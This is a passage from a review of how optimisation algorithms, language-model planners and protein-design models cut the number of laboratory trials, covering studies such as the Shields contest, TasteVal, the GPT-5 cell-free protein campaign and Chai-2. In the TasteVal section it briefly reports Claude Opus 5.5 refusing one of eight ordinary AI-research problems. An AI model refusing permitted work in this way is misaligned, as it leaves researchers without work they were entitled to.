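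The other comes from the work on Clio. The review describes it as "random search vs. human", but it probably measures how fast the robot works. The published paper compares Clio with a person only in the number of measurements each can make in a day. An earlier version, *Autonomous optimization of nonaqueous battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation and machine learning* (Dave, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021), estimated that Clio would finish the same 40 experiments in a third fewer working days than a graduate student, mainly because it runs all night.

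That version also estimated that Clio needed a third as many trials as a student, but the student was hypothetical. The team assumed that a student would test every mixture in a grid of five values for each of three variables, or 125 trials, and compared that with Clio's roughly 40. A student who looked at the results along the way could have stopped much sooner.

A much better test compared 50 chemists and engineers with an algorithm. The review describes this test, but it has no acceleration factor. *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) used a reaction in which palladium helps join two ring-shaped molecules. The yield depends on the base, the solvent, the temperature, the concentration and the ligand, a molecule that attaches to the palladium and changes how it behaves. The team ran all 1,728 combinations of the options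 in the laboratory, then turned the results into an online game. Players chose five experiments at a time, saw the real yields and could continue for up to 20 rounds. They included industrial chemists from Bristol-Myers Squibb, along with students and professors from four universities.

The chemists started better. Their first five experiments gave yields about 15% higher than the algorithm's, which were chosen at random. By the fifteenth experiment, the algorithm had overtaken them on average. Its lead became statistically significant only after the fifth round, or 25 experiments. It typically found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and all of its 50 runs found them eventually. Among the people, 28 of 50 came within 1% of the highest yield. (The review's statement that none of the experts found the optimum therefore makes them sound worse than they were.)

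Most studies use random search as their reference. Only three combinations gave a full yield, and a random search without repeats would take an average of 432 trials (1,729 ÷ 4) to find one of them, about nine times as many as the algorithm took. The chemists also did far better than random search. More than half of them came very close to the maximum within 100 trials, while a random search of that length would find one of the three best combinations only 16% of the time.

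Many players also stopped early, often because they thought they had found the best conditions. Shields and colleagues therefore compared the results under two extreme assumptions. The algorithm was clearly better if the players who stopped would never have improved, but there was no significant difference if they would all have reached 100% in their next round. The true difference lies between these extremes, and stopping early is itself a human weakness that an algorithm can correct.

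The contest was also slightly uneven in other ways. The players couldn't look anything up, as a working chemist would. The algorithm had quantum-mechanical calculations describing the ingredients, and the team had tuned its settings on six other reactions, although it supposedly began with no knowledge. Its greatest strength was that it consistently found the best conditions, even from a poor start, partly because it tried an unusual ligand that the best reactions all shared.

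When the team gave the algorithm the chemists' first five choices for this reaction, it began with higher yields but then progressed much as it had from a random start. The benefit may have been limited because the algorithm received only the chemists' choices, without the reasons behind them.

### Why noise and sharp peaks cost trials

To find out why the savings vary so much, Adesiji and colleagues simulated searches with two variables in which the results formed a single smooth hill. They changed the shape of the hill and ran 100 campaigns for each version. Raising the peak relative to its surroundings greatly increased the enhancement factor but hardly affected the acceleration factor. Making the hill steeper increased the number of trials the algorithm needed, roughly in proportion to the steepness.

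On a wide hill, most trials land on the slope, and a few of them are enough to show the direction of the top. If the hill is narrow, most trials land on the flat ground around it and show only that the peak is somewhere else, so a planner does little better than random search. The extreme case is the single contaminated bottle among 1,000, where no planner can do better than chance.

Up to that point, though, a steeper hill can increase the algorithm's relative advantage. Halving the hill's width in both directions leaves a quarter of the area, so random search needs about four times as many trials. It also makes the hill twice as steep, which in these simulations roughly doubled the number of trials the algorithm needed. A large acceleration factor can therefore be a sign of a hard problem that still takes many trials.

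Noise makes a hill harder to find because it hides the lower slopes. Suppose a trial lands where the true result is 2 units above the flat ground, but single readings scatter by 5 units. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of readings, so reducing it to 1 unit takes 25 readings, enough to make the slope reasonably clear. In the simulations, noise sharply increased the number of trials needed to find the steepest hills and had much less effect on gentle ones.

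Researchers can therefore save trials without a better algorithm. They can make their measurements more precise, as MacLeod and colleagues also recommend, or restrict the search to a promising region, which makes the peak wider relative to the space searched. A chemist who knows how a reaction responds to concentration can also broaden a sharp peak before the first trial by choosing a suitable scale. If the reaction is sensitive to concentrations between 0.001 and 0.01 but the search runs up to 1, nearly all of the change falls in the first hundredth of a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1, it fills a third of the range.

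### Other algorithms and other measures

Nick Sahinidis, a chemical engineer at Georgia Tech, thinks self-driving laboratories rely too much on Bayesian optimisation. In *Data-driven Optimization* (2026), he argues that it works well when there are few variables and results change smoothly, but struggles with dozens of variables, strict physical limits, noisy measurements and choices between separate options, such as solvents. He compared 42 search programs on 502 mathematical problems with one to 300 variables. Within 2,500 evaluations, Bayesian optimisation solved about 9% of the problems, while a new method that divides the search space into regions and models them solved 81%. A set of eight programs with different strengths solved 88%.

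This is a striking result for a method that almost every laboratory uses, but it may not hold for physical trials. The problems were computed, and 2,500 evaluations is far more than most laboratories can run. Clio ran 42 trials, and each of the barrel campaigns ran 100. A program that does best after 2,500 evaluations may not be ahead after 50. Sahinidis also describes a physical campaign in which a different kind of algorithm adjusted six variables of a solar cell. A test on real materials would have to run both kinds of algorithm on the same cells, with the same small number of trials.

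The review contains smaller signs that standard Bayesian optimisation can be improved. On one computed problem with ten variables, a version with a more flexible model needed an eighth as many trials as the standard one. Acceleration factors from different studies can't be meaningfully multiplied, but factors for the same problem and target can. If one algorithm were five times faster than chance and a second were eight times faster than the first, the second would be 40 times faster than chance.

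All of these comparisons count trials as if each cost the same, and they reward only success. Suppose 30 trials show that no mixture in a certain range conducts electricity. The campaign has no acceleration factor, because it never reached a target, yet it could save the next laboratory the same 30 trials. *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes a measure that would give credit for this:

return on experiment = information gained ÷ cost

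The information is the reduction in the model's uncertainty about untested recipes. The cost can include time, chemicals, money, environmental damage and computing, so researchers could see when an algorithm saves cheap trials by using expensive calculations.

The measure relies on an algorithm's estimate of its own uncertainty, which can be wrong. An overconfident model would appear to have learned a great deal from very little data. Under the proposal, laboratories must therefore report how often real results fall within the model's predicted ranges. Even with accurate uncertainty estimates, the measure may not suit every purpose, since an engineer who only wants a better battery gains little from knowing exactly how bad the poor mixtures are.

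## Language models as planners of experiments

In the contest over the palladium reaction, the chemists, who already knew a good deal about ligands and solvents, chose better experiments at first, but the algorithm used the results more consistently and was choosing better ones by the end. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, might combine these strengths. Its training covers much of what chemists have published, and if it can also learn from experimental results, it might need fewer trials than either the chemists or the algorithm.

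### How knowledge could save trials

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) describes a planner of this kind for a laboratory that grows cells to make antibodies. A language model uses the literature to propose promising ranges for temperature, acidity, oxygen and feeding. A statistical model ranks the options using past results, and a checking step removes any that the equipment can't run.

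Even vague knowledge can narrow a search a great deal. If the literature shows which half of the range to search for each of six variables, the search space shrinks by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. The laboratory would otherwise need trials to get those 6 bits of information. Ruling out unworkable conditions in advance also saves trials. If one proposal in four would boil off the solvent, a campaign of 40 trials produces only 30 useful results.

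A language model might also suggest a cause or an ingredient that nobody had listed. The formal methods for choosing experiments can't do this, because they compare only the hypotheses they start with.

Hur and Lee intend to count the trials their planner needs to reach a target and compare it with human planning, random search, grid search and ordinary Bayesian optimisation. They report no results, so they haven't yet shown that the planner saves trials.

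### Language models against Bayesian optimisation

*Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers* (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 language models with six versions of Bayesian optimisation on six sets of reactions. Chemists had already tested every combination of ingredients in each set, so a computer could look up the results. Each method ran 20 campaigns of 20 rounds on every set. The language models received the list of options and all the results so far, and had to give reasons for each choice.

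The best language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on the five sets with a single goal. Their advantage was largest where fewer than 5% of the combinations worked well. They also spread their choices more widely over the ingredients than Bayesian optimisation did. Bayesian optimisation did better on the sixth set, where the aim was to make a lot of one product and little of another. MacKnight and colleagues also recommend it for continuous variables, such as temperature, and for unfamiliar chemistry.

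These results measure how good a recipe each method found in a fixed number of rounds, not how many trials a language model saves in reaching a given yield. On one of the six sets, random search also typically came close to 100%, so no planner could do much better.

The result also depends on how well researchers set up the competing method. Bayesian optimisation needs a numerical description of each ingredient, and in this study detailed chemical descriptions improved results on one set of reactions and worsened them on two others. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) replaced the published statistical model for one reaction problem with a better-tuned one, which performed significantly better. A language model that beats a standard optimiser might therefore lose to a carefully tuned one. The review *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis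 From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that a fair comparison uses strong, purpose-built methods rather than random search.

Some language models also wasted trials in ways that an ordinary optimiser can't. MacKnight and colleagues told the models never to repeat an experiment, but several often did. Others proposed options that weren't on the list, and each such proposal used up part of the budget.

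### Remembering the answer

All six sets of reactions came from published papers, so a language model could have seen the results during training. Recalling a result would save trials for a chemist who needs exactly that reaction, but it is weak evidence of how many trials the model would save on a new reaction.

MacKnight and colleagues point out that the models also did well on a dataset published so recently that it was unlikely to be in their training data. The dataset covers amide couplings, among the most familiar reactions in drug chemistry, so the models could still draw on prior knowledge of similar reactions, as a good planner should.

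Memorisation does happen, though. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* dropped a set of 192 perovskites, a family of crystals, from its main comparison because the language models showed strong signs of having memorised it. *DASH* (2026), which combines a language model with Bayesian optimisation, checked for memorisation on four chemistry benchmarks and detected none. Its tests included asking the model to pick the true result from plausible false ones, fill in a hidden entry from a published table, and look for the best recipe without seeing any results.

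### Good starts and good finishes

*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) compared three methods on simulated reactions with six variables. Ax, a standard program for Bayesian optimisation, reached a nearly perfect yield but was slow because it had to find the right region from scratch. LLAMBO, which relies on a language model, started well but levelled off far below the best yield. Sara, which uses a language model to choose the region and a Gaussian process to search within it, matched or exceeded Ax's final yield with substantially fewer simulated experiments.

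This is the same pattern as in the contest between the chemists and the algorithm, and it suggests using both methods together. But the simulated reactions were formulas based on well-known chemistry, so knowledge from the literature was probably a reliable guide, which it might not be in a new area. Hur and Lee single out a hybrid called LGBO because its designers proved a limit on how much bad suggestions from the language model can harm the search.

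A bad start matters less if the planner learns from its mistakes. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested whether language models do. The task was to find genes that strongly affect a cell when switched off. In each of five rounds, a planner could test 128 of more than 18,000 genes. In half of the comparison, the team shuffled the results without telling the planner, so that each gene was paired with another gene's result.

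The table gives the average number of important genes found. The last column is what 640 random tests would find among 18,000 genes.

| Data set | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, true results | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled results | Best statistical method | Random choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IL2 | 59 | 58 | 148 | 23 |
| IFNG | 79 | 79 | 74 | 33 |
| Carnevale | 44 | 42 | 38 | 34 |
| Sanchez | 32 | 34 | 39 | 33 |
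| Sanchez Down | 52 | 58 | 42 | 33 |

On the first two sets, which concern immune signals, Claude's prior knowledge made it about two and a half times as good as chance. But shuffling the results had almost no effect on its performance, so it was learning little or nothing from them. If results don't affect later choices, the laboratory might as well run all 640 trials in a single round and avoid the wait between rounds.

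Gupta and colleagues conclude from small, freely available models that statistical methods outperform language models. However, the table shows Claude ahead of the best statistical method on three of the five sets.

Newer models do use experimental results. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), every language model tested performed worse when it wasn't told which genes had turned out to be important. A program trained to adapt to results still did better than the general-purpose models.

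### Trials that separate theories

A planner can learn from every result and still choose trials that teach it nothing. Suppose a biochemist wants to know how an enzyme's speed depends on the concentration of its raw material, S. Under the standard law, the speed rises and then levels off. Under a rival law, too much raw material clogs the enzyme and slows it down again:

standard law: speed = 100 × S ÷ (10 + S)

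rival law: speed = 100 × S ÷ (10 + S + S²/100)

Both laws predict a speed of 9.1 at a concentration of 1. At a concentration of 100, the standard law predicts 91 and the rival 48. A biochemist who believes in the standard law could run twenty trials at low concentrations and see it confirmed every time without testing it against the rival. One trial at a high concentration would probably show which law is right.

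*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such trials. A small language model generates many possible laws, and a larger one uses them to write a main hypothesis, some alternatives and a list of conditions to explore. The system then runs the experiment for which the candidates' predictions differ most, and fits every candidate to the results. It also refits them to random samples of the data to check whether the same law is consistently best. Once one is, the system uses later experiments to determine that law's constants.

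The team tested the system on 57 simulated enzyme problems. Each had seven adjustable inputs, some of which made no difference, and the system had to find the exact form of the law. It succeeded in 35% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, the language model used in the system, scored 0% when working alone, even when it could write and run code. Alone, the model tended to offer a textbook law without testing which inputs mattered. The model's knowledge was the same in both cases, so the gain came from the procedure around it.

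Bayesian experimental design, which chooses experiments by expected information gain, scored 32%. It solved 78% of the easy problems, compared with 56% for LLM-AutoSciLab, because the right law was usually already among its candidates. It solved none of the hard problems, while LLM-AutoSciLab solved 43%. This would be expected if language models can suggest laws that nobody listed. But the percentages imply that Kabra and colleagues scored Bayesian design on only 38 of the problems, including just three hard ones, so its score of zero on those isn't strong evidence.

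Across three benchmarks, the strongest rivals that chose their own experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match the team's system. Elsewhere, Kabra and colleagues report that on two of the benchmarks the runner-up didn't catch up even with five times as many, so the exact saving is unclear. All the experiments were simulated and free of noise. Noise in real experiments would make small differences between predictions harder to detect. Experimenting only where theories disagree can also miss something that none of them predicts, as happened with the narrow peak in Cang's test.

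### A water tunnel and a protein factory

Few groups have let a language model plan a long series of physical trials. In *Towards an AI Fluid Scientist*, Feng, Ye and Fan (2025) connected such a model to a water tunnel containing two cylinders, one behind the other. A motor shook the front cylinder, and the rear one could swing freely. Vibrations like these can damage offshore platforms and heat exchangers.

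The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted that shaking the front cylinder at about 0.6 hertz, the rear one's natural frequency, would make the rear one swing more. The first round of 20 trials showed that shaking the front cylinder at 0.7 to 0.8 hertz strongly reduced the swing. But the plan had left out trials with the front cylinder at rest, which were needed to measure the reduction, so the second round of 48 trials added them. A third round of 34 trials searched in steps of 0.02 hertz around the best frequency, and a fourth round of 20 checked the findings. The best setting, at 0.82 hertz, reduced the swing by 77.5%.

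Feng and colleagues compare these 122 trials with a full grid of more than 3,000, 25 times as many. But nobody ran the grid, and a competent engineer wouldn't have planned one, since searching coarsely and then more finely around the best result is an obvious strategy for a person too. People also chose among the model's hypotheses and judged its plans. The campaign shows a language model recovering quickly from a wrong prediction, but not how many trials it saves compared with an engineer.

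OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a much larger campaign to find a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells, which Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. The proteins form in a mixture of DNA, cell extract and chemicals. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed the mixtures and Ginkgo's robots tested them. The best mixture produced a fluorescent test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe.

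OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 reactions, counting each different mixture once. The robots normally tested each mixture four times, which makes about 144,000 trials, and Smith and colleagues report almost 150,000 data points. OpenAI also stresses that GPT-5 needed only three rounds to set the record once it had data tools, web access and the relevant papers. Those rounds covered about 15,000 mixtures, or roughly 60,000 trials.

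The campaign therefore got a better result by running many trials in a few large rounds. GPT-5 may still have needed fewer trials than another planner would have, but no other planner worked on the same problem. The team also switched to a different DNA design and a better cell extract halfway through. The new recipes use less extract and DNA, which account for more than 90% of the published recipe's cost, but the robots added the same fixed amounts of both to every mixture, so that part of the saving didn't come from GPT-5's choices.

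GPT-5's knowledge led it to suggest ingredients that an ordinary optimiser could not have chosen, because the team hadn't put them on the original list. Before it had seen the paper with the record recipe, it suggested adding ribose, potassium phosphate and a cheaper form of the building blocks of RNA. All three turned out to be important in that recipe.

GPT-5 designed twice as many plates of mixtures as the team needed, and a program rejected any that the robots couldn't make. Of the 480 plates that ran in the six main rounds, only two had fundamental errors. On one, a unit-conversion mistake left every well with only glucose and ribose.

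### Against the best of 24 experts

None of these studies compares a language model with capable researchers on the same problem. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) made that comparison on eight problems from AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. Each experiment consisted of training and testing a program, so none was physical.

The planner, whether a person or a model, described each experiment in words, and the same coding program carried it out, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them tried each problem, and the best attempt became the standard to beat.

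Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate, a result that took an expert 40 hours of experiments would take the model about 17. (It refused to work on one of the eight problems, and leaving that problem out for everyone hardly changed the figure.)

This is better evidence than a comparison with random search, because the experts were good and had spent 4 to 16 hours reading up on their problem. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured chip time, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5.5 ran fewer experiments. It could have run more, shorter ones. A biologist usually can't shorten experiments by making them smaller, because a small culture grows no faster than a large one.

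The problems also suited a machine because every experiment returned a quick and reliable score, whereas in much physical research, working out what to measure is part of the job. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from an older model, Opus 5.0. Its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, although with so few problems this could be chance. The experts could see their scores, so the 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare under equal conditions.

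Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether extra thought can replace experiments. They made Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, instead of waiting. It then often wrote down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would cancel a run. Its efficiency was 1.38 times as high, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

Good predictions would save experiments, because there is no reason to run one whose result is already known. The team asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the study. The crudest method is to assume that the next score will equal the last one. Recent models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the best accuracy the noise allows.

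The experts remained better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, rarely repeated a run. That habit would do more harm in a biology laboratory, where measurements are often much noisier, because a planner that mistakes a lucky result for an improvement will base its next trials on that error.

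Opus 5.5's advantage came from combining and adjusting known methods rather than inventing new ones. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model check 540 of the models' final submissions against the literature. Neither these nor the experts' submissions contained an entirely new component. Engineers improve many physical processes the same way, but the result leaves open whether a language model could supply the missing idea in a problem like Mercury's orbit.

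### When to stop, and when to give up

A planner also has to decide when the experiments have answered the question. Continuing past that point wastes trials, but stopping too early may waste many more if the next researcher builds on a mistake.

Feng and colleagues built a second version of their water-tunnel system that ran without people once someone had picked a hypothesis. After each round, a language model judged whether the evidence was sufficient. It judged that the first 96 trials already supported the main predictions but that more were needed, so the system ran four further rounds, the last of which repeated the original 96 settings. Feng and colleagues report 222 trials in total, but the rounds they list add up to 314. They also found that the model too readily judged hypotheses confirmed, and that the version in which people checked each step often gave better results. As a remedy,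 they propose a language model specialised in judging.

Shah and Kartik (2026), in *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?*, propose an automatic check that doesn't rely on a language model's opinion. Their program, CARTOGRAPH, measures how badly the best theory on its list fits the data. If the misfit exceeds a set limit, the program withdraws its conclusion and reports that the right theory is probably not on the list.

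They tested the program on simulated data about how the body absorbs and removes a drug. In three cases, none of the listed theories could describe the true process. Each time, the program picked a theory in the early rounds and withdrew it later as the misfit grew. In a fourth case, where a listed theory was nearly right, it kept its answer. The best theory's uncertainty estimate did not reveal the problem in any of the first three cases, because a wrong theory can make very confident predictions. The limit has to be set carefully, because raising it from 0.25 to 0.35 made the program accept all three wrong answers.

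Shah and Kartik also applied the check to 40 materials that the A-Lab had originally reported making. A later reanalysis by hand confirmed 36 and found the other four inconclusive. The check flagged all four, along with four of the confirmed ones, so a laboratory using it would have had to re-examine eight materials instead of 40. This was a favourable test, though, because they had used the confirmed claims to set the limit.

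Sometimes the right decision is to abandon a whole type of experiment. Suppose a pharmacologist gives volunteers a drug by mouth and measures its concentration in their blood. The concentration would be the same if half as much of the drug reached the blood but spread through half the volume, so no number of trials with pills can distinguish the two cases. One injection can help, because the whole dose is then known to reach the blood. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes a planner that checks its current theory for this problem and can report that "no experiment of this kind can help", which would spare the pharmacologist any further trials with pills.

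## Learned models that raise the share of successful designs

Most of the planners described so far chose from a list of candidates that people had drawn up. A model trained on past experiments can reduce the number of trials by putting better candidates on that list in the first place. Protein design gives the clearest numbers, because a laboratory can test many designs in the same way and measure the share that work, called the hit rate.

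Antibodies are immune system proteins that stick to a particular target, and many modern drugs are antibodies. A few loops at the tip largely determine what an antibody sticks to. A loop of ten amino acids, each of 20 possible kinds, has about ten trillion possible sequences, nearly all of them useless against any given target. Drug companies have usually relied on an animal's immune system to find useful antibodies or screened libraries of up to billions of them.

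### From thousands of designs to twenty

*Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), a preprint from the company Chai Discovery, describes Chai-2, a model that designs antibodies. The model starts from the target's three-dimensional structure and up to four amino acids that mark where the antibody should attach. One part generates antibodies atom by atom. Another predicts how each would fit against the target, which helps rank them, and the laboratory makes only the top few.

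The company tried this on 52 targets, with up to 20 designs for each. Of the 701 designs, 109 bound their target, a hit rate of 16%, and 26 targets had at least one binder. The work took one round of less than two weeks. Earlier computational methods rarely had hit rates above 0.1%, so their users had to screen thousands to millions of designs.

The formula given earlier for random search, with 0.05 in place of 0.5, shows how many designs a laboratory needs for a 95% chance of at least one binder, if every design has the same independent chance of working:

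| Hit rate | Designs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 16% | 18 |
| 50% | 5 |

Raising the hit rate from 0.1% to 16% narrows the candidates by a factor of 160, equivalent to gaining 7.3 bits of information before the first trial. This achieves most of the possible reduction in trials. Another threefold improvement, to 50%, would reduce the number of designs to test by only another 13.

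The comparison with earlier methods is loose. Chai Discovery ran its own tests, and it concedes that earlier groups had reported on too few targets for a direct comparison. Testing a hundred times fewer designs also shortens the work by much less than a hundredfold, because laboratories that screen thousands of designs typically test them together. They grow the designs on the surfaces of yeast cells, mix all the cells with the target and keep those that stick to it.

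### Why half the targets gave nothing

Chai-2 designs included a binder for 50% of targets. If each design had an independent 16% chance of binding, testing 20 per target should have produced a binder for 97% of targets. Part of the gap arises because the company tested fewer than 20 designs for many targets, about 13 on average, but even 13 should have produced a binder for nearly 90% of targets.

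The calculation fails because the hits are concentrated on a few targets. Six of the 52 targets account for 56 of the 109 binders, and for one of them, a protein called TNFL9, all 15 nanobodies (small single-piece antibodies) bound. If half the targets were easy, with a hit rate of 31%, and the other half were impossible, the average would still be about 16%. Thirteen designs would then succeed on 99% of the easy targets and none of the others, which is almost exactly what happened. Real targets presumably lie between these extremes, but the average hit rate is still a poor predictor of success on the next target.

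Clustering also changes what a laboratory should do after repeated failures. If every target had a hit rate of 16%, ten misses in a row would not be unusual, and the eleventh design would be as likely to succeed as the first. In the half-and-half case, ten misses leave only a 2% chance that the target is an easy one, so the laboratory should stop ordering similar designs and change something else.

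Nabla Bio's *JAM-2* (2025) suggests switching between nanobodies and full-length antibodies when one format fails on a target. Nabla, a competitor of Chai-2's developer, took 16 of Chai-2's targets and tested 45 designs in each format against each target. On average, 39% of the nanobodies and 18% of the full-length antibodies bound. If each full-length design independently had an 18% chance of binding, at least one of the 45 would almost always work. Yet Nabla found full-length binders for only five of the nine targets on which it compared them with Chai-2's designs. Whenever one format failed on a target, the other worked, so Nabla found a binder for all 16 targets.

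The two companies also failed on different targets. Nabla found nanobodies for four targets where Chai-2 had found none, and found none for TNFL9, where every Chai-2 nanobody had worked. A target's difficulty therefore depends partly on the model and the format, and may also depend on the test. Nabla points out that Chai Discovery used copies of TNFL9 joined in pairs, which can make weak binding look strong. Leaving out the 15 TNFL9 nanobodies lowers Chai-2's hit rate from 16% to 14%.

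Changing where the antibody attaches can also help. In another experiment, Nabla chose 20 sites on each of ten targets and screened about 600 designs per site. For half the targets, between 30% and 70% of the sites yielded a binder, and the rest yielded nothing.

### Results from other groups

Several groups have since reported high hit rates with few designs. *19个项目18个成功，6个GPCR靶点全获命中！国产AI制药再破技术天花板* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, covers a developer's report on a model called MMDesign. MMDesign produced tens of thousands of candidates per project and narrowed them to between 9 and 50 for testing. Of the 453 candidates tested, 139 (31%) bound, and 18 of 19 projects yielded at least one binder. *BoltzGen* reports that tests by several laboratories found strong nanobody binders for about two-thirds of nine unfamiliar targets, with 15 or fewer designs tested per target.

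The share can be higher still on a favourable target. In *ProteoCraft* (2026), 29 of 35 designs bound PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours hide from the immune system and that many earlier design studies had used. These designs were miniproteins, which are small, rigid and easier to design than antibodies, and with which Chai-2 reached 68%. In *ProteoCraft*, four of the nine nanobodies that the laboratory managed to produce against another target bound it.

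The most thorough test is *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). Anthropic gave two of its Claude models a 16,000-word guide to running a design campaign, and the models chose the binding sites, ran publicly available design programs and ranked 30 miniproteins per target. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs without knowing which model had produced them or how it had ranked them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound (27%), and 14 of 15 targets had at least one binder. A sixteenth target clumped together during the tests, so another 120 designs yielded no information.

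The ranking was useful. Testing only the top design in each of the 41 ranked lists would have found a binder for 20 of them (49%), compared with a success rate of 28% for the lists as a whole. But the hits were again concentrated in certain lists. The top five designs bound 44% of the time, so if the hits had been independent, 94% of the lists would have had a binder among their first five. Only 27 of the 41 (66%) did.

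The hit rate ranged from 72 out of 90 on one target to 0 out of 90 on another, a bacterial protein that binds the sugar maltose. The computer scores barely predicted which targets would be hard, so a laboratory would have had to run trials to find out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median scores were 0.68 to 0.70 for designs for the three least successful targets and 0.72 for designs for two of the successful ones.

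More computing may have raised the hit rate. When one of the models was run on a single target at a time, with 2.8 times the computing budget per target, 143 of 390 designs bound, compared with 104. Running it on one target at a time may also have helped, and Shanehsazzadeh can't separate that effect from the effect of the larger budget.

Six of the targets had been used in open competitions, which allows a rough comparison with capable people. Claude had a higher hit rate than the entrants on four of the six. On RBX1, a protein that helps cells dispose of other proteins, entrants needed 27 designs per binder (9 out of 245) and Claude needed about three (28 out of 90). However, the conditions differed, and Claude's reading list included reports on the competition for RBX1 and three other targets. The entrants also varied widely in skill, so their overall hit rate is easier to beat than that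 of the best entrants.

### The trials already in the archive

These models reduce the need for new experiments by learning from the results of old ones. Since the 1970s, laboratories have deposited the protein structures they determine by experiment in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Each entry records the positions of a protein's atoms, and often how two proteins fit together. Chai-2's structure-prediction component was trained on entries deposited before the end of September 2021 and on structures predicted by other models.

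AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, shows the same process in a simpler case. It predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024) notes that biologists learned early on that proteins with similar sequences take similar shapes, so an experiment on one protein also tells biologists about others. The archive now holds about 245,000 structures determined by experiment, and AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million, over 800 for each one in the archive. The predictions vary in quality, but each old experiment evidently helps answer many new questions.

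Chai-2 also relied on earlier trials more directly. Chai Discovery excluded targets if they or a close relative had a known antibody. But it chose only proteins that the archive already showed in contact with another protein, and it took the binding sites from those contacts. Researchers had therefore already determined each target's structure and a site where another protein could bind.

This fits Kelly's argument, because protein designers had the data only after thousands of laboratories had spent half a century producing and sharing them. Researchers in a field without such an archive can't expect the same reduction in experiments until somebody builds one.

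### Did AlphaFold reduce laboratory work?

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the rate at which laboratories determine protein structures by experiment has remained "almost unchanged" despite the availability of free predictions. Fewer experiments might have been expected, because each takes a lot of time and money.

Laboratories do seem to have changed what they study. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked the structures in the archive and found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2 appeared. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that researchers who use AlphaFold2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures than other researchers, based on an analysis it supported by the Innovation Growth Lab. However, the most productive groups may simply have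 adopted the tool sooner. Users could also have deposited more while the total stayed flat, if other groups deposited less.

Predictions also help researchers interpret experiments. In X-ray crystallography, for example, the pattern of scattered rays lacks part of the information needed to reconstruct the protein, and a roughly correct predicted shape can provide a starting point. By January 2023, about 850 deposits in the archive had an accompanying paper that used AlphaFold.

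AlphaFold may have saved trials even though the total stayed flat, because laboratories may have used the freed equipment on proteins nobody would have attempted before. The shift towards novel proteins suggests that AlphaFold redirected laboratory work rather than reducing it.

### Where the training data run out

A model can design binders for targets unlike those in its training data. Chai Discovery checked its results on the 43 targets least similar to any with a known antibody. Its model had produced binders for 24 of them, a slightly higher share than in the full set of targets.

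The models get some proteins wrong. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) discusses AlphaFold's poor predictions for proteins that switch between two shapes. It also cites a small protein for which AlphaFold's confident predictions closely resembled a structure from the training set but didn't match the measured one. A laboratory that relied on those predictions would have designed its experiments around the wrong shape.

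Models can do much worse on other kinds of molecules. Aptamers are short strands of DNA or RNA that fold up and stick to a target, much as antibodies do. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) tested 1,441 DNA strands against the muscle protein myoglobin and found that 292 bound. It then measured how often each of several programs scored a randomly chosen binder above a randomly chosen non-binder. The structure predictors did so about half the time, which is no better than chance, so using them to choose strands for testing would have saved no trials.

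Even for antibodies, data are scarce on most properties other than structure. To become a drug, an antibody must also be "developable", which means, among other things, that cells produce enough of it and it stays stable without clumping. In *Ginkgo Datapoints Antibody Developability Competition outcomes* (2026), van Niekerk, Moller and colleagues gave 113 teams measurements of 246 antibodies and asked them to predict five such properties for 80 others.

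They scored each prediction by rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a useless one. The best scores were 0.71 for hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water, and between 0.31 and 0.39 for the other four properties. Suppose a laboratory tests only the antibodies that a model ranks in the better half. If the values follow bell curves, about 60% of those antibodies belong in that half when the correlation is 0.31 and about 75% when it is 0.71, compared with 50% for a random choice.

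The teams' models had scored higher on the antibodies they were trained on than on the new ones. In predicting how much antibody cells produce, the best score fell from 0.64 in checks within the training data to 0.31 on the new antibodies. Van Niekerk and colleagues conclude that the field needs larger, more standardised sets of measurements. Collecting them would require more experiments before the models could reduce the number needed.

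### Binding and everything else

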